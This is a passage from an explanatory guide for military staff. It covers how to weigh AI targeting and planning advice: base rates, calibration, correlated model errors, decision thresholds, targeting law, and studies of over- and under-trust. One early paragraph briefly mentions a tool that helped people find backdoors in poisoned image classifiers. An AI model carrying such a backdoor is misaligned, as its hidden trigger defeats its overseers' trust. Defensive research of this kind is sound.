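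Radiologists in one project saw similar past scans as an explanation of how software detected collapsed lungs. They became better at predicting what the software would conclude than whether the patient had a collapsed lung. An analyst could likewise learn which buildings the tool will mark as command posts without learning which ones are command posts.

Several of the programme's clearest gains were for developers. A method that checked whether a network was using the right part of an image raised the network's accuracy on similar types of aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%. Another tool helped people find backdoors in poisoned image classifiers, and in 2020 a person using it outperformed the automated systems then available. These results are consistent with Wood's view that engineers benefit most, but they do not show that a staff officer gains nothing.

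### Three checks a staff can make in minutes

An officer cannot run a randomisation test during an operation. The following checks work with any tool that lets users change its inputs and open its sources. A headquarters should require both features in the contract.

Staff can test an explanation by changing an input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If the explanation gives the vehicles 41 points, the analyst removes the image that shows them and runs the tool again. The score should fall to about 30%. If it stays near 80%, either the explanation is wrong or another feed contains the same information, and the staff needs to know which. With a planning tool, the officer should first run the original request two or three times to see how much the answers vary anyway, then delete the sentence about what the commander expects and run it again.

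The officer opens the cited source, finds the sentence that is supposed to support the claim, and checks the source's date and where its author got the information. If time is short, the officer should start with the claim that would change the decision if it were false, because a summary with twenty references may depend on just one of them.

**An officer can test an explanation by asking what evidence would reverse the advice.** A useful answer names something that a drone or patrol could look for before the decision. For the two-storey building, that would be an empty street outside. A language model's answer is another explanation and may also be unfaithful, so the officer should check it by adding the imagined evidence to the input and running the tool again. If a plan to attack from the east stays the same after the officer adds a report that the enemy's reserve has moved there, the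 plan did not depend on the reserve, even if the tool's written reasoning cited it.

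## Working out how much a single prediction is worth

The commander can learn from a faithful explanation why the tool marked the two-storey building, but not how likely the building is to be a command post. That also depends on the **base rate**, how common command posts are among all the buildings the tool examined. A picture of one building doesn't show the base rate, which can greatly change what the 82% means.

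### From 82% to 27%

Suppose that the supplier got the 82% from a test on 1,000 buildings and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the tool gives every building it marks the same score. The tool has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate in the town as in the test, but a much smaller share of the town's buildings are command posts.

| | Supplier's test | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Command posts | 200 | 20 |
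| Other buildings | 800 | 980 |
| Command posts marked (90%) | 180 | 18 |
| Other buildings marked (5%) | 40 | 49 |
| Marks that are right | 180 of 220 (82%) | 18 of 67 (27%) |

The supplier's figure was accurate for the test, but the town has a different mix of buildings, which is an example of distribution shift. Nearly every building in the town is civilian, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false marks, in this case 49 out of 67.

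The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the mark = odds before the mark × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate).

The tool marks 90% of command posts and 5% of other buildings, so a mark multiplies the odds that a building is a command post by 18. In the town, the odds start at 20 to 980 and rise to 360 to 980, which is a probability of 360 ÷ 1,340, or 27%. In the test, they started at 200 to 800 and rose to 3,600 to 800, or 82%.

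The intelligence staff has to estimate the number of command posts, perhaps from the enemy units it believes are in the town and the headquarters such units usually set up. The probability is 15% if there are 10 command posts and 43% if there are 40, so even a rough estimate shows that 82% is much too high.

Even 27% is too high for this building, because the tool's latest image was taken at one in the morning. In the tests in towns at night, the tool had a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. At those rates, a mark multiplies the odds by only 2.5, and the probability is about 5%. Those tests were small, so the 5% is uncertain too.

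### What a second report adds

Suppose that a patrol that has not heard about the label also reports a command post in the building, and that patrols have the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as the tool had in the supplier's test. If the two reports are independent, the staff can multiply the odds by 18 again. The odds rise from 360:980 to 6,480:980, a probability of 87%.

Independence here means that the tool's mistakes do not make the patrol's mistakes more likely. If the tool misidentifies a clinic, the patrol must be no more likely to misidentify that clinic than any other civilian building.

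Suppose instead that the second report is an analyst's summary that repeats what the tool found in the same imagery. The summary would call the building a command post whether the tool was right or wrong, so it multiplies the odds by one, and the probability stays at 27%. In both cases the commander sees two reports that agree. Without knowing their sources, the commander can't tell whether the probability is 87% or 27%.

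Many cases fall in between. A second tool from another supplier might examine the same image and mark 95% of the command posts that the first tool found, but also half of the buildings that the first tool wrongly marked. Its agreement multiplies the odds by 1.9 and raises the probability to 41%.

A staff might hope to get independent opinions by asking several language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this by having models judge which of two answers was better, on questions where the right choice was known. They converted the overlap in the models' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

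equivalent number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. In the main test, ten judges built from five small models had a correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, the three were worth about 1.4 judges. They all made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

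The equivalent number measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, but it does not predict how often the majority will be right. On one dataset, adding weaker models to three leading ones doubled the equivalent number but made the majority less accurate.

Other studies found similar overlap on different tasks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer at least about twice as often as chance would predict, and more accurate models shared more of their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models' rough estimates of quantities and found that they tended to err in the same direction on the same items. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than the rest. None of these tasks was military, but the results give a headquarters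 good reason to treat a second language model's agreement as weak support. A patrol or a new drone flight is likely to add more because it collects new evidence.

### Calibration and how to check it

**Calibration** is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 buildings an 80% chance of being a command post, about 80 of them will be command posts. Testers check calibration with a reliability table, which groups past predictions by stated confidence and lists how many in each group were right.

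Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved mathematics problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model gave a probability of success for each one and then tried to solve it. After the researchers removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
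|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

Comparing the last two columns in each row shows how well calibrated the model was. In the 80–89% band, a well-calibrated model would have solved six or seven of the eight problems, but this one solved three. The last row contains only one problem, so it provides almost no evidence. Across all 87 problems, the model's average predicted chance of success was 62%, but it solved 10%.

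The scores were still useful for ranking. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it scored at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. If a targeting tool behaved this way, the staff could use its scores to decide which buildings a drone should visit first, without treating them as actual probabilities. The study was a severe test because the model was predicting its own success on problems that mathematicians had not solved.

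Calibration is usually better on ordinary questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them now old. On average, they were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one task, the models guessed the age at which a person would die. They put the chance that their guess was within a year of the right age at 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. A headquarters is likely to want advice most on hard questions, where a model's stated confidence is least reliable.

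The Brier score combines calibration and accuracy in one number:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so a lower score is better. A prediction of 82% that proves wrong scores 0.67, while one of 27% scores 0.07. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues used this score to compare 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Someone who guessed at random and honestly reported 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it.

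*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model's stated confidence is just more text. The model has learned how people express confidence, not how often it is right. Developers can correct its figures using cases they kept out of training, and a headquarters can do the same with local records. If 12 of the last 40 buildings with scores in the eighties proved to be command posts, the adviser should report about 30% for the next building that scores in that range. With only 40 cases, the true figure could plausibly lie between 18% and 45%. The correction also applies only where command posts are about as common as they were among those 40 cases. The tool that marked the two-storey building was well calibrated in the supplier's test but badly overconfident in the town.

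### Words for likelihood and grades for sources

Intelligence reports often express probability in words. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's rules for US intelligence agencies, gives each term a percentage range. "Unlikely" and "improbable" mean 20–45%, "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. On this scale, the building is "very likely" to be a command post going by the figure on the screen, but "unlikely" to be one going by the arithmetic.

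Readers may understand the words differently. In survey results reproduced in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022), the median reading of "likely" was 70%, which is within ODNI's range. The median for "improbable" was 10%, but ODNI's range for that word starts at 20%. A CIA survey found that policy offices consistently attached lower probabilities to such expressions than intelligence analysts did. Official scales may not solve the problem if analysts ignore them. One practitioner wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he had written or edited used ODNI's framework. A headquarters should require a percentage range beside every such word, including those a language model writes.

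ODNI also separates likelihood, which describes the event, from confidence, which describes the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. Analysts must not state both in the same sentence. An analyst might write about the building, "The building is unlikely to be a command post. We have low confidence in this judgment because the newest image is nineteen hours old and we can only estimate how many command posts are in the town."

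The tool's "82% confidence" label refers to what ODNI would call likelihood, but an intelligence officer could easily take it to mean that the sources are good. The National Intelligence University lists the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it.

Armies also grade their sources. The US Army scale in *Intelligence source and information reliability* uses letters for the source's record and numbers for the information. The letters run from A for reliable to F for unknown, and the best number requires confirmation by independent sources. A tool that nobody has tested locally should start at F, however high its score. A summary of the tool's own output is not independent, so it cannot raise the prediction about the building to the best number.

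### The probability needed to act

Whether 27% is enough depends on what the commander intends to do. Let p be the probability that the building is a command post, W the cost of acting wrongly and H the cost of wrongly holding back. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × W, and the expected cost of holding back is p × H. Acting has the lower expected cost when

p > W ÷ (W + H).

Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) uses it to derive two thresholds that separate cases where a doctor should withhold treatment, test further or treat at once.

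Suppose the commander judges that striking a civilian building would be four times as bad as leaving a real command post alone. The threshold for a strike is then 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%. The 82% on the screen is above that threshold, but the corrected figure of 27% is well below it. An independent second report raises the probability to 87%, which is enough for a strike.

The threshold for sending a drone is far lower. If a wasted flight is one twenty-fifth as bad as missing a command post, the threshold is about 4%, and even the night-time estimate of 5% is enough. But the flight is worth making only if its result could change the decision. If the drone is independent of the tool and equally accurate, a positive result raises the probability from 27% to 87% and a negative one lowers it to about 4%, so the commander would strike after a positive result and hold back after a negative one. Running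 a second program on the old image would take fewer resources but could leave the probability at 27% regardless of the result.

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, propose a similar comparison for deciding whether a target is a military objective. They also consider the chance that the attack will destroy the target and the chance that its destruction will have the desired military effect. If the enemy has a second headquarters ready, destroying this one might bring only half the benefit. Halving H would raise the threshold from 80% to 89%, so 87% would no longer be enough.

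### Objections to the calculation

A commander has no obvious way to put a number on a patient's death. Schmitt and Schauss accept that nobody can calculate these values precisely, and warn against using their formulas mechanically. The staff can avoid the need for such numbers by describing what a threshold would mean over many decisions. At a threshold of 80%, the commander accepts up to one wrong building for every four command posts. Striking every building the tool marked in the town would mean hitting 49 wrong buildings to destroy 18 command posts. A commander can reject that without assigning a number to anyone's life, though reasonable commanders will still disagree about closer cases.

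Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, makes a more fundamental objection. If the required certainty depends only on how bad each mistake would be, a sufficiently valuable target could justify deliberately attacking people who are probably civilians. The formula does allow this. If the commander thought sparing the command post would be three times as bad as a wrong strike, the threshold would fall to 25%. The building, with a 27% chance of being the command post, would pass even though it was almost three times as likely to be something else.

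Haque argues that killing is morally worse than letting die, and would forbid an attack unless the soldier reasonably believes that the person is a combatant. The required certainty may vary with the consequences only above that minimum. Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, would set the minimum at the preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), and gives little weight above it to the difference between killing and letting die. Both write about attacks on people, but their reasoning applies equally to attacks on occupied buildings.

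Schmitt and Schauss reply that existing law balances military and humanitarian considerations, and that Haque brings in ideas from outside it. They set no fixed threshold and would tolerate more doubt when a target is more valuable. But the law also limits what the balance can justify. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023), Schmitt explains that the Pentagon's revised manual requires commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. They may attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions. Schmitt and two colleagues had earlier urged the Pentagon to recognise the presumption at least where most of the evidence points to civilian status, as it does at 27%.

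The formula is safest when used only to raise the required probability above the legal and moral minimum, never to lower it below that minimum. A building known to be a working clinic that the enemy is not using for military purposes remains protected, however highly the commander values the benefit of hitting it. Even if a building is certainly a command post, the commander still has to consider separately whether the expected harm to nearby civilians would be excessive.

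### Forecasts without a usable base rate

The staff can estimate how many buildings in a town are command posts, but a base rate for an attack on the northern bridge tomorrow is much harder to find. Suppose the enemy has attacked the bridge on 3 of the last 60 nights, or 5%. On 4 of the 60 nights, the enemy had moved bridging equipment forward, and it attacked on 2 of those 4, or 50%. The staff could defend either percentage as the base rate, but both may be wrong for the enemy's new commander, who arrived yesterday and has no record.

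A base rate is usable when there are many past cases, they resemble the present one, and the conditions that produced them still hold. Lorry breakdowns often meet these tests, but enemy attacks often do not, because the enemy chooses when to attack and changes plans after seeing the defence. Asking a language model the same question 30 times does not help, because the spread of its answers measures how much the model varies, not how often the enemy attacks.

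The staff can still say whether each piece of evidence makes an attack more or less likely, even if nobody can say by how much. If the enemy usually moves bridging equipment before an attack and seldom at other times, the movement makes an attack more likely. Under ODNI's standards, analysts should also state the assumptions a judgment depends on, assess plausible alternatives (here, perhaps a feint or an exercise), and identify indicators that would change the judgment.

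The action threshold can also reduce the need for an exact forecast. If moving a reserve company to the bridge needlessly would cost one-ninth as much as losing the bridge undefended, the move is worthwhile when the chance of an attack exceeds 10%. The staff does not have to choose between estimates of 30% and 70%, because both lead to the same order. If the estimates run from 5% to 50%, the staff should look for evidence that would settle whether the chance is above 10%.

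The staff could replace the tool's 70% with this report: "We cannot give a reliable percentage for an attack on the northern bridge tomorrow. Bridging equipment has moved forward, which fits either an attack or a feint. We assume that the new commander will use the equipment as the last one did. Ammunition lorries moving to the river would make an attack more likely, and the equipment's withdrawal would make it less likely. Moving one company is justified if you think the chance is above 10%."

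## Guarding against too much and too little trust

A staff can calculate that a mark deserves 27% confidence, not the 82% shown on the screen, and still act on the higher figure. It can also ignore a mark that deserves 87%. Researchers have found both errors in experiments with soldiers, cadets and members of the public. Their results vary a good deal, partly because only some participants could check the advice themselves.

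### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In the largest of these experiments, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested aircraft recognition among 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more pictures, in which part of the aircraft was hidden.

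In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The researchers described the source of the recommendation as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said it had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Recommendations were right or wrong at random.

People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by a technology but not enough to see its limits. However, they counted every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the results show how much people relied on AI, not how often they were wrong to do so. The 16% figure is also uncertain because only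 25 people answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

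| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch to right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Modelled chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and so could not mislead anyone. The last row comes from a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice, about half the total, so its figures are about twice as high. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. Its 95% confidence intervals are 15.0–21.3% for the public and 4.4–12.1% for the cadets.

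A commander who wants to know how often an analyst will follow a tool's mistakes should look at the modelled figures. Even these figures understate the risk for an analyst who starts with the right answer, because they include participants who had already chosen the wrong answer and had no need to switch.

The 45% does not show that people reject nearly half of the good advice they get, because it seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice. The 236 cadets judged five easy pictures each, or 1,180 in all, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice. That makes about 519 rounds, close to the 516 in the table, so Kahn and colleagues can't have kept only the rounds in which the cadet and the AI disagreed. They nevertheless treat the 45% as the rate at which people rejected correct advice, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias.

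The two groups also differed in skill. Cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice, so some of the public's switching was reasonable. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five pictures give only a rough measure of ability.

The cadets paid more attention than the public to how the adviser was described. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was said to be fully tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. The paper's summary table gives overall switching rates about twice as high as these, so the contrast is more informative than the exact figures. It made little difference to the cadets whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust, but the "tested"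 adviser in the experiment was wrong as often as the other. Responding to such a description is sensible only if it is true. Any supplier can write that a tool has been extensively tested, so an officer should ask for the test results.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become widely used. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. But by 2025 many people had seen a chatbot make a confident mistake, which could have made them more careful with any AI. A new public sample from 2025 would settle this. The cadets were also volunteers, mostly men and all from one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets' training may have helped, but the study cannot separate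 its effect from the effects of these other differences.

### A replica of a targeting system

Evidence from serving personnel points towards too little trust. For *Black Box Warfare*, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026) reconstructed the interface and functions of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

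Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical writing often assumes that officers will rubber-stamp whatever a machine recommends, and rarely tests the assumption. He also warns that this is one study with clear limits, but its result counts against the idea that soldiers defer to AI whenever they encounter it. Whether it shows algorithm aversion depends on how accurate participants could reasonably expect each source to be. A soldier may reasonably prefer an intelligence officer who can answer questions and be held responsible for a mistake.

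According to Shereshevsky, more detailed information removed the difference between the two sources. The abstract, which Schneier reproduces, claims only that explanations reduced the aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the advice.

Officers who treat proposals from people and machines equally may still judge them badly. The extra detail may have helped officers recognise sound proposals, or only made officers easier to persuade, and approvals would rise in either case. An experiment can distinguish the two only if it includes both sound and unsound proposals and counts the approvals of each. A headquarters that adds explanations to overcome its officers' doubts should run the same test before calling the change a success.

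There is also a moral reason to be careful about removing this kind of reluctance. The officers were most reluctant about strikes that would do the most harm to civilians, where a false mark has the worst consequences. If the tool deserves more confidence than they give it, the remedy is to show them its results in similar conditions.

### When people can see for themselves

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a study in Australia by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, found hardly any reliance on AI. The researchers showed 81 officer cadets film clips in which a stranger, who might be carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone, approached friendly troops. Each cadet played the gunner of a remote weapon and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those a recognition system produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

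The labels had no significant effect on the cadets' decisions. The researchers suspected that the first 54 cadets had seen the objects too clearly to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still made no significant difference, apparently because the cadets trusted their own eyes. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume soldiers will pay attention to it.

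The cadets often misjudged what they saw. They made the right decision an estimated 94% of the time when a man in military clothing carried a rifle, but only 32% of the time when he carried an unusually shaped camera, which means they would have shot him about two-thirds of the time. Those estimates are for clips with wrong labels, but correct labels did not significantly improve decisions. Too little trust can therefore do harm, since a gunner who had taken a correct "camera" label seriously would have held fire. With so few cadets, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the labels, especially in the blurred clips.

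People behave differently when they cannot check the advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as an enemy or an ally. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say which it had been and whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They were students and people recruited online, with no military training, but they took the simulated choice between killing an enemy and killing civilians seriously.

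The two experiments suggest that people rely on a machine when they have little evidence of their own. Horowitz and Kahn found a smaller effect in the same direction. After AI advice, their participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. An analyst with a sharp photograph of the two-storey building can form an independent view of its roof. A planning officer who reads that the enemy's reserve will probably stay south of the river has much less to check that forecast against, and so is in more danger of accepting it.

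### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot

The USS *Vincennes*'s 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner has served as an example of both too much and too little trust. Wood blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, among other things. Kahn and colleagues call it an example of algorithm aversion, saying that the system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner but the crew rejected that identification.

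The findings of the US Navy's own inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, fit neither description well. The ship's recorded data showed a plane climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them and sending a military one. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what they saw. The captain had under four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time.

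The crew misread correct data, partly because they had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether a plane was climbing. They did not weigh a recommendation and reject it. A display that showed the word "climbing" might have helped them, but a warning about trusting machines too much or too little would not have.

The Patriot losses of 2003 are a clearer case of over-reliance. During the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile and shot it down, killing its crew of two. Ten days later, another Patriot unit killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The error was more dangerous because Army crews normally left the system in its automated settings.

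The British inquiry into the shooting down of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its course changed. The crew acted as they were trained, so it would be misleading to attribute the error to a weakness in their psychology.

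Patriot crews also faced an unfavourable base rate. They had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but there were few enemy missiles and a great many friendly aircraft. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the campaign. Even a very low error rate was therefore likely to produce a misidentification.

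### The dispute over Lavender

The most serious recent allegation of over-trust concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) sets out both sides of the dispute. Six Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* and its partner Local Call that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and had "zero added value as a human". Sources also described an internal assessment that about one identification in ten was wrong.

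The Israeli military disputes this account. It calls Lavender a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and says being listed does not make a person a lawful target. For a related system, Habsora, it said analysts must investigate each suggestion independently and get an authorised officer's approval. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of operators deciding on strikes within seconds were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they say Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

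If the officers' figures are right, checking 37,000 people at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, so ten officers could do it in less than three working days. At five minutes each, it would take more than 3,000 hours. An error rate of one in ten would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though that rate came from an assessment nobody has independently audited, and not everyone on the list was attacked.

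If Kahn and colleagues are right, the threshold mattered more than the individual officer, as Wolf also argued. An analyst ordered to approve everyone above a certain score can comply without trusting the system, so training analysts to be more sceptical would change little. Anyone investigating a mistaken strike therefore has to ask who set the threshold and what they knew, as well as how long the analyst looked at the screen.

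Some evidence suggests that senior officers lacked this information. The NZ Herald reports concerns within an Israeli intelligence division that machine learning was concealing flaws, and says that reports to senior leaders did not show how intelligence was produced. A commander who cannot tell whether a judgement came from an analyst or a model cannot know how much to trust it.

### Why a campaign differs from an experiment

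None of these experiments reproduced the workload, fatigue and time pressure of wartime analysis. The cadets at West Point judged ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes. An analyst in a war may judge hundreds of buildings in a shift, at the end of a week of shifts, while other officers wait for the answer. Tired people have less energy for checking, and approvals seem more routine as they accumulate.

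They also tested people one at a time. In a headquarters, an analyst who rejects a mark may have to explain the decision to a superior who has promised a certain number of targets by morning. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that standing procedures could lead people to rely on AI more than its accuracy warrants, even when the people are not biased. They propose studying teams to find out whether this happens.

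Most of the experiments measured only what people did with advice they received. They could not measure omissions, such as failing to look for a launcher because the tool had not marked one. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) raises the related concern that AI may determine which options reach a commander before the commander starts to compare them.

Finding more targets can also lead to more harm, even if nobody trusts the machine too much. Shereshevsky points out that the law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and that armed forces have often limited their attacks because they could find only so many targets. A staff that once found 100 lawful targets a year might find 50 a day with AI. According to a study from the Open University of Israel, described by Asharq Al-Awsat, if AI cut the error rate by 90% but multiplied the number of targets by 300, there would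 be 30 times as many mistaken identifications. Shereshevsky acknowledges that it is an open question whether armies would strike less without these systems.

### Why a better tool can make people careless

The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time. A headquarters would soon stop using a tool that poor, but a more accurate one may be harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

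This is probably because checking stops seeming worthwhile. An analyst who finds an error in one of every ten marks is regularly reminded to check. If the tool is wrong once in 200 marks, the analyst may go several days without finding an error, and each check that finds nothing makes the next one feel less necessary.

Analysts who check a better tool less carefully can cancel out the improvement. Suppose an old tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 marks and its analysts catch 80 of them, which leaves 20. A new tool makes only 40 errors, but the analysts have relaxed and catch 15, which leaves the headquarters with 25 mistakes, five more than before.

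When a tool is very accurate, it may be best to check its output less often but more thoroughly. Five careful examinations of the marks closest to schools and clinics are probably more useful than 50 quick looks across the whole set. For strikes, every target needs verification, so the staff can't reduce the number of checks and has to find other ways to make sure each one is done carefully.

### Recording a judgement first

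One remedy is to have analysts write down their own judgement before the tool shows its answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that transparency did no harm when people had first made their own estimates. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this method and two others meant to make people think before accepting advice, which were delaying the advice and requiring people to press a button to see it. In a task about the nutritional content of meals, with about 200 participants, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But participants liked them less, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more.

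Recording a first judgement does not always prevent too much trust. Holbrook's participants recorded theirs, and most still gave way when the robot disagreed. The practice works best when the analyst has enough evidence to form a real opinion. It may also make people keep their first answer when the tool is right.

The record is still valuable because it lets a headquarters measure both errors properly. In an exercise with known answers, the adviser can calculate

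over-reliance = wrong advice followed ÷ cases where the analyst was right at first and the tool was wrong,

under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ cases where the analyst was wrong at first and the tool was right.

Suppose that in 40 cases the analysts start with the right answer and the tool is wrong, and they switch to the tool's answer in 10, an over-reliance rate of 25%. In another 30 cases they start with the wrong answer and the tool is right, and they keep their answer in 18, an under-reliance rate of 60%. These analysts would gain more from seeing the tool's successes than from more training on automation bias. Neither rate includes cases in which the analyst and the tool agreed from the start, which avoids the problem with the 45% from West Point.

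### Practising with planted errors

The adviser can also use known false marks to train analysts as well as test them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 24 people a simulated control system with software that diagnosed its faults. Those who experienced rare failures of the software during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others did, but the training did not completely solve the problem of too little checking. The sample was small and a control system is very different from a battlefield, but experiencing a failure seems more effective than hearing that failures are possible.

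The exercise should include correct marks that look wrong. If every surprising mark turns out to be false, analysts will learn to reject surprising marks, and a mark on a well-hidden command post is likely to be surprising. Analysts also need to find out soon after each decision whether the mark was correct. Planted errors must stay out of live target lists unless the software can reliably remove them before anyone acts, since a forgotten false target could lead to a real strike.

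### Asking for a reason and keeping a log

A screen can require the analyst to give a reason before approving a mark. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about the output and verify it independently.

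A prompt that the analyst can answer with "matches AI assessment" only adds a few seconds' delay. A question such as "What evidence outside the tool supports this?" is harder to answer without checking other sources. At a high tempo, analysts may still start pasting in the same sentence, so somebody should read a sample of the answers every day.

Many oversight proposals would also make officers log each time they override the machine. Logging only overrides could make over-trust worse. If rejecting a mark means filling in a form and approving it takes one click, a tired analyst has a reason to approve. The log should therefore cover both approvals and rejections and take equal effort for each.

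A log can reveal a problem even before anyone knows which marks were false. In the invented town, the staff expected about 49 of the tool's 67 marks to be wrong. If an analyst rejects only seven, at least 42 false marks have probably got through. The same rejection rate would be less worrying in the supplier's test, where 82% of the marks were right. Staff therefore need an estimate of how often the tool is wrong to judge whether analysts are overriding it often enough. A fixed target such as "reject at least 10%" would only teach analysts to meet the quota, not to identify false marks.

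### Limiting approvals per hour

The case for limiting how many marks an analyst can approve per hour rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. If analysts need five minutes to check a mark, none should approve more than 12 an hour. The commander sets the limit in advance and the software enforces it, so nobody has to argue for more time during an attack.

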